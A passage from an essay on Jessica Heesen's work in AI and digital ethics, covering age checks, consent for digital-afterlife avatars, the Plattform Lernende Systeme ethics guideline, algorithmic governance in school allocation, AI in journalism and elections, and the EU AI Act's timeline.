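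Metaverses make age checks harder, because a child can borrow a headset after an adult has passed the check. A provider could detect children by analysing voices and movements, but it would have to monitor every user constantly. For most virtual worlds, a check at the entrance seems the lesser evil, even if it misses some children, with stricter rules for adults-only areas.

The number of services that require an age check also matters. The Austrian report *Altersfeststellung im digitalen Raum* (Fischer and Pauls, 2026) discusses checks for pornography and violence, but also for social media, addictive services and AI chatbots. If all of these require checks, adults will have to prove their age for much of what they ordinarily do online.

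### Consent after death

The digital afterlife is the continued presence of dead people through their data, including chatbots and avatars that imitate them. It is a harder case than children's data because the dead, unlike children who grow up, can never decide about their data themselves. Heesen worked on the digital afterlife in the project Edilife, which ran from July 2022 to February 2024 according to the University of Tübingen.

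*Ethik, Recht und Sicherheit des digitalen Weiterlebens* (Ammicht Quinn, Heesen et al., 2024) presents the results. The other five authors are Martin Hennig and Meitzler from the IZEW, and Kunz, Waldmann and Ines Geissler from Fraunhofer SIT. The text begins with the programmer Eugenia Kuyda, who used thousands of text messages from her dead friend Roman Mazurenko to build a chatbot that imitated him. Her idea later led to Replika, a service that offers artificial friends and partners.

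Meitzler (2024) divides services of this kind into those that select stored recordings and play them back unchanged, and those that generate new statements from a person's data. An avatar of the second type can produce statements that the person never made but might have made if still alive. The dead person may have agreed to the use of old messages, but could not have known what the system would generate from them.

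Geissler alone wrote the legal part of the study, so its positions are hers rather than Heesen's. Consent is fairly simple while the person is alive, because they can sign a contract with the provider to train an avatar and give explicit consent for sensitive data such as voice recordings or health information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation no longer covers them after death. Member states may pass their own rules for dead people's data, but Germany has not.

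A right of personality remains after death and protects a person's reputation and life story against gross distortion. Close relatives can enforce it, as can someone the person chose while alive. Under German law, using the person's image also requires the consent of the surviving spouse or partner and the children, normally for ten years after the death. Geissler thinks this consent rule probably also covers a lifelike avatar.

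Messages also contain information about other people. A woman who trains an avatar on her family letters passes on details about her brother, who may never hear of it and so can't consent. Geissler would still allow this on the basis of legitimate interests, a ground in data protection law that requires weighing the interests of both sides. The woman wants a faithful portrait, and the intrusion on her brother is small if only a few relatives use the avatar, since she probably told them the same stories while she was alive. The system could also leave out surnames and gradually "forget" details about other people.

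This is plausible for a private avatar that repeats old stories, but less convincing for one that invents new statements about the brother, or for a provider that uses the family's conversations to train its AI, a possibility Geissler mentions. She holds the provider responsible for the processing in any case. An avatar can't be liable for revealing a relative's pregnancy or divorce, because it isn't a legal person.

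The interests of the dead and the bereaved can also conflict. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues describe relatives who want no avatar because they fear that its statements will overwrite their own memories. Others may want to keep talking to it for longer than the dead person intended. The authors doubt that an avatar would help them much with their grief. Users who know that every answer is automatic may find little comfort in it, while a perfect illusion would go against the demand that providers label AI as AI.

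The law leaves several of a dead person's wishes about their avatar unprotected. The avatar may reveal something true that the person said in confidence, as long as this does not damage their honour. Its character may gradually change, as long as the result does not grossly distort the person. No one has a right to live on as an avatar, so a provider or relative can delete it against the person's wishes.

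Geissler recommends that people leave instructions in their will and appoint an executor to ensure they are followed. She also proposes requiring providers to ask users, while they are alive, how long their avatar should remain active and who may talk to it. Providers should identify the accounts of dead users and delete them after a certain time, unless the user or the heirs have decided otherwise. The question about duration is the most useful of these measures, because most people will never put instructions for an avatar in their will but might answer a question when they set one up. It does not help people whose relatives commission an avatar of them after their death.

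In *Digital Afterlife and the Future of Collective Memory* (2024), Meitzler, Heesen and their Tübingen colleagues Hennig and Ammicht Quinn also consider the public's interest. They discuss how AI representations of the dead could affect what a society remembers, as more and more people can leave behind a public version of themselves that others can talk to. IZEW's *Martin Hennig* also lists a 2025 chapter by Heesen and Hennig on the ethical limits of "deadbots".

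There is a strong case for some public uses. The study describes an exhibition at the German National Library in Frankfurt where visitors can ask Holocaust survivors questions. The software recognises keywords and plays a matching clip from long recorded interviews, so the survivors' words remain their own. A generative avatar could answer more questions, but visitors would no longer know whether they were hearing testimony or a plausible invention, which matters a great deal when the subject is a historical crime.

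Ammicht-Quinn begins an essay on the afterlife industry with *hic jacet*, "here rests", the words that marked Christian graves for centuries. bidt's *Digital afterlife*, which cites the Edilife study, likewise treats forgetting and being forgotten as human needs that digital services should make possible. The public has good reason to preserve a survivor's testimony for as long as it can, but there is seldom such a reason to preserve a private person's avatar. An end date that the person chose while alive would respect their wishes and let the family stop using the avatar.

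## Ethics and regulation of AI: the work at Plattform Lernende Systeme

Most of Heesen's writing on AI, much of it for Plattform Lernende Systeme, takes effect only if a legislator or provider adopts it. The same is true of Geissler's proposals for avatars.

### The platform and Heesen's role in it

The members of Plattform Lernende Systeme are volunteers from research, business and civil society, according to its progress report for 2024 and 2025, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025) ("Shaping AI responsibly"). The research minister, Dorothee Bär, and acatech's president, Claudia Eckert, chair the steering committee that runs the platform.

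The members meet in working groups and publish options for action. Nobody, including the ministry, has to follow these. Some members come from companies that build AI, such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Their involvement probably makes the advice more practical, but it may also make members less likely to agree on anything that would cost those companies much.

It is unclear when Heesen began to lead the working group on law and ethics. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Responsibility in Technology Development*, an interview with her, describes the group's AI ethics guideline as developed "under the direction of Jessica Heesen". The guideline appeared on 1 October 2020, so she was very probably leading the group by then, although the phrase could mean that she directed only the work on the guideline.

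The group has had several names, partly because of translation. The German papers from 2020 and 2023 call it "IT-Sicherheit, Privacy, Recht und Ethik" (IT security, privacy, law and ethics), which the platform has translated into English in at least two ways. By 2025 Heesen headed "Recht und Ethik" (law and ethics). According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 3*, this is now one of two sub-groups, alongside one for IT security and privacy.

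Heesen's only documented co-head is Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar at the University of Cologne. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics* still listed the two as heads in September 2025. Christoph Bieber, one of Heesen's co-authors on real-time public spheres, and the Dresden legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg took over on 1 January 2026, as Bieber's institute, CAIS, announced in *Christoph Bieber Takes Over as Co-leader* (2025).

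Heesen is therefore no longer head or co-head, and biographies that say she is, such as bidt's, are out of date. She and Rostalski remain ordinary members of the law and ethics sub-group.

### The ethics guideline

The German government's AI strategy calls for "ethics by, in and for design". Heesen (2020) took up this phrase in *Ethik-Briefing* ("Ethics briefing"), written with three other members of the group, Armin Grunwald, Tobias Matzner and Alexander Roßnagel. The four want companies to consider ethics throughout the life of a system. A company already makes ethical choices when it decides how to earn money from AI, before any engineer starts work.

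The paper assumes that AI should serve the common good, avoid harm, comply with the law and work reliably enough to pose no unacceptable safety risk. It then sets out three values, each with principles that spell it out and conditions for putting it into practice.

| Value | Principles | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Autonomy; taking responsibility | Explainable and understandable results; a choice of products; open interfaces |
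| Justice | Equality; non-discrimination; diversity; fair access to the benefits of AI; sustainability | Duties to provide information; clear accountability |
| Privacy and personality | Retreat from the public; anonymity in public; informational self-determination; integrity of personal identity | Transparency about data; minimal data collection; privacy built into the design |

The values can conflict, and the paper doesn't rank them. In an epidemic, for example, individual self-determination may have to give way for a time so that everyone gets equal health care. As a rule of thumb, the riskier a system is, the more weight developers should give to ethical principles.

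One of their examples is a large company whose personnel managers use an algorithm to pre-sort job applications. The developers trained it on data about the people the company had hired over the past ten years. Most were men, so the algorithm learned to count being male as an advantage and systematically gave women lower scores without the managers knowing.

A developer following the guideline would start with the training data. It could remove variables such as sex and disclose how it did so, or use data that represent women well enough. Removing sex as a variable may not be enough, because the algorithm could still mark down applicants with a career break, more of whom may be women. The developer would therefore also watch for new discriminatory features that arise through machine learning. It would make fairness a goal alongside efficiency, keep its records and training data so that others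 can trace a decision later, and have an outside body certify the software.

The employer would tell applicants about the software, train its staff, check samples of the recommendations and set up a way to complain. A person would make the final decision. When checking the samples, the employer would have to compare the scores of men and women with similar qualifications, because each score may look reasonable on its own.

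The advice to applicants is the weakest part. The authors suggest that people affected by AI withhold data that could lead to discrimination, or avoid discriminatory systems, wherever possible. They recognise that this has disadvantages and want the market to offer a choice of products. That choice helps someone buying a voice assistant, but an applicant can't choose the employer's software.

The guideline also describes what three companies were already doing. Deutsche Telekom adopted AI rules in spring 2018 and made them part of the security and privacy check for new products. SAP wrote an internal handbook and set up an external advisory board. The start-up datanizing described its product to customers as a "Swiss army knife for text analysis", so that they knew AI was involved without having to understand it. The metaphor tells customers what the product is for, but it hardly provides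 the explanation of particular results that the guideline also requires.

### Weak and strong regulation

Critics often object that ethical guidelines have no force. Deutsche Telekom, for example, could drop its rules whenever it liked. Heesen largely accepts this objection. In the interview on responsibility, she calls codes of ethics from companies and professional societies weak forms of regulation, and legal and state requirements such as certification strong ones. She sees a use for both. Both rest on the same values, and ethicists can work out in a guideline what a legislator might later require.

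She and her co-authors also write that ethical design is not always enough, because people make mistakes, technology fails and users misuse it. They add that even when a company has taken good measures, one must still ask whether the state should regulate. The case for the guideline is therefore that it prepares for law and fills gaps in it, a more modest claim than that companies can regulate themselves.

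Heesen's example of SyRI supports this view. The Dutch social affairs ministry used the program to look for people who might be receiving unemployment or housing benefits in error. An ethics code could have reminded officials to treat claimants fairly, but the ministry stopped using the program only when the courts prohibited it.

Heesen divides the responsibility for systems this sensitive. Administrative staff must understand the system at least in outline and be able to overrule it. The authority must make sure that the system it buys is reliable and non-discriminatory, and the developers must check the training data.

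Regulation also needs an aim, and in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Focusing on the common good*, Heesen says that this aim depends on one's idea of human beings. If people mainly seek profit, it makes sense for companies to use AI to sell them more than they need through personalised advertising. She thinks people also want community and social recognition, and that recognition could motivate developers to build AI for social and ecological ends. The state could help by supporting volunteers and inviting tenders for civic technology. Recognition may be enough for someone who builds an app for their neighbourhood, but large models need expensive computing power, so public money seems more important.

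Heesen also objects to the claim that citizens simply have to trust AI. She wants society to accept mistrust first, because only then can users form their own view of the risks and benefits. Transparency helps them form that view, but it builds trust only if they can also refuse the AI system. By this standard, telling job applicants about the sorting software is not enough to earn their trust.

Asked whether AI requires more intervention in the free market, Heesen replied that there isn't really a free market, because companies such as Google hold strong monopolies. She wants a fair distribution of the profits from AI and a plural economy in which well-meaning individual developers can compete.

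### Algorithmic governance

Public authorities raise a different problem because citizens can't switch to another provider. In the interview for the progress report, Heesen uses the term "algorithmic governance" for cases where algorithmic decision systems directly influence political steering. Her examples are predictive policing, automated border control, and systems that manage health care, energy and water in "smart cities".

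She also gives a small example of AI that supports decisions, assigning pupils to primary schools. Suppose a town has two schools with 100 places each, and 200 children are about to start. If officials tell the system to keep journeys short, it will send most children from the wealthy district to one school and most from the poorer district to the other. If they want a better social mix, some six-year-olds will have to cross the town. If they also want to keep siblings together, the system will have fewer places left for either aim.

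The system can find a good solution for any combination of these aims, but it can't determine how many extra minutes of walking a better mix is worth. That is a political question, and whoever sets the weights answers it, even if that is a software company that chose the default settings. Heesen argues more generally that AI developers "inscribe" in their software purposes and preferences that benefit some groups and may harm others, and that people should not mistake the results for practical necessities.

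An official then receives the list of 200 names. Heesen insists that AI should support human decisions, and that people must keep oversight and the authority to decide. In practice, she says, they often leave decisions entirely to AI because they lack time or skills, or trust it too much. An official with one afternoon for the whole list will probably just sign it. To exercise real oversight, the official would need to know which aims the system weighed, have time to notice a child in a wheelchair whose school has no lift, and be free to change the result without getting into trouble.

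The school example would come close to algorithmic governance if the town council stopped debating catchment areas and accepted the system's result each year. The council would then no longer be making the policy, even though no one had decided to hand it over.

Heesen's view of AI gives another reason to keep people in charge. In a signed statement in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a short paper from September 2025, she writes that AI calculates patterns and understands nothing, whether it is working on traffic lights or love poems, and that it can't hope for anything because it has nothing to lose. She calls superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) only an interesting thought experiment. The paper has two editors and lists Heesen as one of three experts, so only the signed statement is clearly her own.

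The statement is a good argument against leaving the school list to a machine, since someone should be able to understand what a decision means for a child. It is less convincing about superintelligence, because a system might surpass people at research or planning without experiencing anything.

### Journalism and elections

AI also affects the journalism that citizens need to check such decisions. Heesen, Bieber, Lauber-Rönsberg and the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger examined its use in newsrooms in the white paper *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* ("Artificial intelligence in journalism"), published in January 2023. The paper draws on a workshop with journalists in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

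The paper divides journalistic work into research, production and distribution, and identifies large benefits in research. For the Panama Papers, an investigation into offshore companies, an algorithm searched 11.5 million documents that people could hardly have read unaided. German public broadcasters use AI to tag their archives, so that a reporter can find a quotation in an old television programme. AI can also write routine stock market and sports reports, which leaves journalists more time for investigations.

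The white paper warns that newsrooms may come to depend on large technology companies, that biased training data can lead to discriminatory reporting, and that personalised news may encourage filter bubbles. Some journalists also fear for their jobs. The paper describes an editor's judgement as an indispensable corrective and calls for newsrooms to help shape the technology, use it openly and keep reviewing its limits. Newsrooms also need some influence over the tools because an editor can correct a false sentence in a draft but will find it harder to notice a document that the search tool missed.

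Heesen turned to generative AI in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Democratic elections in the age of AI*. She mentions phone calls in which a faked Joe Biden advised Americans on how to vote, and warns that people could blackmail female politicians with fake nude pictures. Such deepfakes can do damage even when nobody believes them, because once people generally mistrust images, a populist can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. This is known as the "liar's dividend".

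She also warns that chatbots often give wrong answers about parties and politicians, and that people must not mistake them for search engines. Chatbots and search engines have since become more similar. In the later interview for the progress report, Heesen says she thinks AI summaries in search engines can make knowledge easier to reach if they are correct. She worries that AI will increasingly draw on content made by AI, which makes facts harder to verify. In 2023, for instance, false AI images of peacock chicks appeared in established search engines.

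Heesen thinks AI could also benefit elections by helping voters compare party programmes, suggesting sources with a different political leaning, and detecting false information and hate speech. But she doesn't expect any technology to secure fair elections. Her remedies are good journalism, independent and diverse media, media education, and people who think before they share something.

These remedies suit the liar's dividend better than a ban on deepfakes would, because a ban cannot prove that a recording is genuine. A trusted newsroom can at least investigate where it came from. The remedies work more slowly against a fake that spreads the night before an election. They also put some of the burden on individuals, although Heesen adds that a democracy also needs stable institutions and infrastructure.

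### The Chapel Hill statement

Many of the companies involved are American, so European rules on AI quickly become a transatlantic issue. In March 2025, researchers from Tübingen and the University of North Carolina met in Chapel Hill to discuss regulation. Twenty of them, including Heesen, signed a paper published in *AI Governance & Democracy* on 5 August (Clark, Baur et al., 2025).

The signatories assume that AI is not inevitable and that democracies can govern its development. They call for transparency about who owns and develops AI, open standards, protection of privacy and children, and stable working conditions. They put collective benefit above efficiency and want to reduce dependence on a few providers. Their principles apply to private companies as well as states.

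Clark and colleagues also compare the legal definitions of AI. The US definition concentrates on what a system does technically, while the EU definition adds that it may act autonomously and adapt after deployment. They think the European wording leads more directly to a discussion of risk. They want a shared vocabulary. The governments had started to work on one in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, but its meetings stopped after President Trump's election.

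The statement is partly a research programme, and several of its goals concern the weakness of voluntary ethics. The signatories want to study what would make companies regulate themselves seriously, and how the real involvement of affected people could prevent "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing anything. They also propose research on stronger antitrust law. Because the statement has twenty signatories from many disciplines, it is better evidence of what Heesen supports than of her own reasoning.

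Keynote speaker Reggie Townsend presented the opposite view at the conference. According to the University of Tübingen's *Scientific Cooperation and Partnership IZEW*, he argued that regulation can become excessive or lose touch with how people build AI, and that companies can hold themselves accountable.

### Innovation and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is strong regulation in Heesen's sense. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Heesen responded in an article with Tori Smith Ekstrand, a media scholar at Chapel Hill who had also signed the statement. In *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*, Heesen and Ekstrand (2025) write that innovation and fairness "are not mutually exclusive" and must exist together. The headline describes the delay as a shift towards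 big tech at the expense of fairness, and they link it to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration.

Critics believe that such rules slow innovation. US Vice President JD Vance has said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it takes off, and that data protection law burdens smaller firms with endless compliance costs. In Europe, Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Like Heesen and Ekstrand, she dislikes the delay, but for the opposite reason, because she thinks the EU has gained time without fixing the law.

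Heesen's best evidence on this point comes from the 2020 guideline. The companies the platform interviewed did not expect ethical standards to put them at a disadvantage, and datanizing's founder, Stephanie Fischer, thought such standards could become a selling point. When Deutsche Telekom and SAP took over the development of a coronavirus app after concerns about its privacy, they made the work more transparent, partly so that more people would accept the app. But these were three companies, all members of the platform, and they were talking about standards they had largely chosen themselves, while binding rules could cost them more.

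The point about smaller firms is harder for Heesen to answer, because she wants small developers to be able to challenge the monopolies. Start-ups can't spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over many products, as large companies can. The guideline partly answers this by suggesting that governments reduce bureaucracy for AI start-ups and fund them. Applying rules only to risky uses also helps start-ups that don't work in those areas.

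The delay has since become law through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). One reason, apart from pressure from companies, was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. They had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard appeared only in October 2026.

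Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and cover social scoring, which Heesen and her co-authors had called incompatible with privacy when combined with facial recognition. They also cover predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime, one form of predictive policing. A ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, including the fake nude pictures Heesen had warned about, took effect on 2 December 2026.

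The high-risk rules will apply to uses such as recruitment and education from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk, along with AI in education that can determine access to schooling. The system that assigns pupils would probably count too, unless it only applies a fixed formula and so isn't AI under the act. Until December 2027, employers and school authorities still have to follow existing data protection and discrimination law, but the additional safeguards in Heesen's guideline remain largely voluntary.
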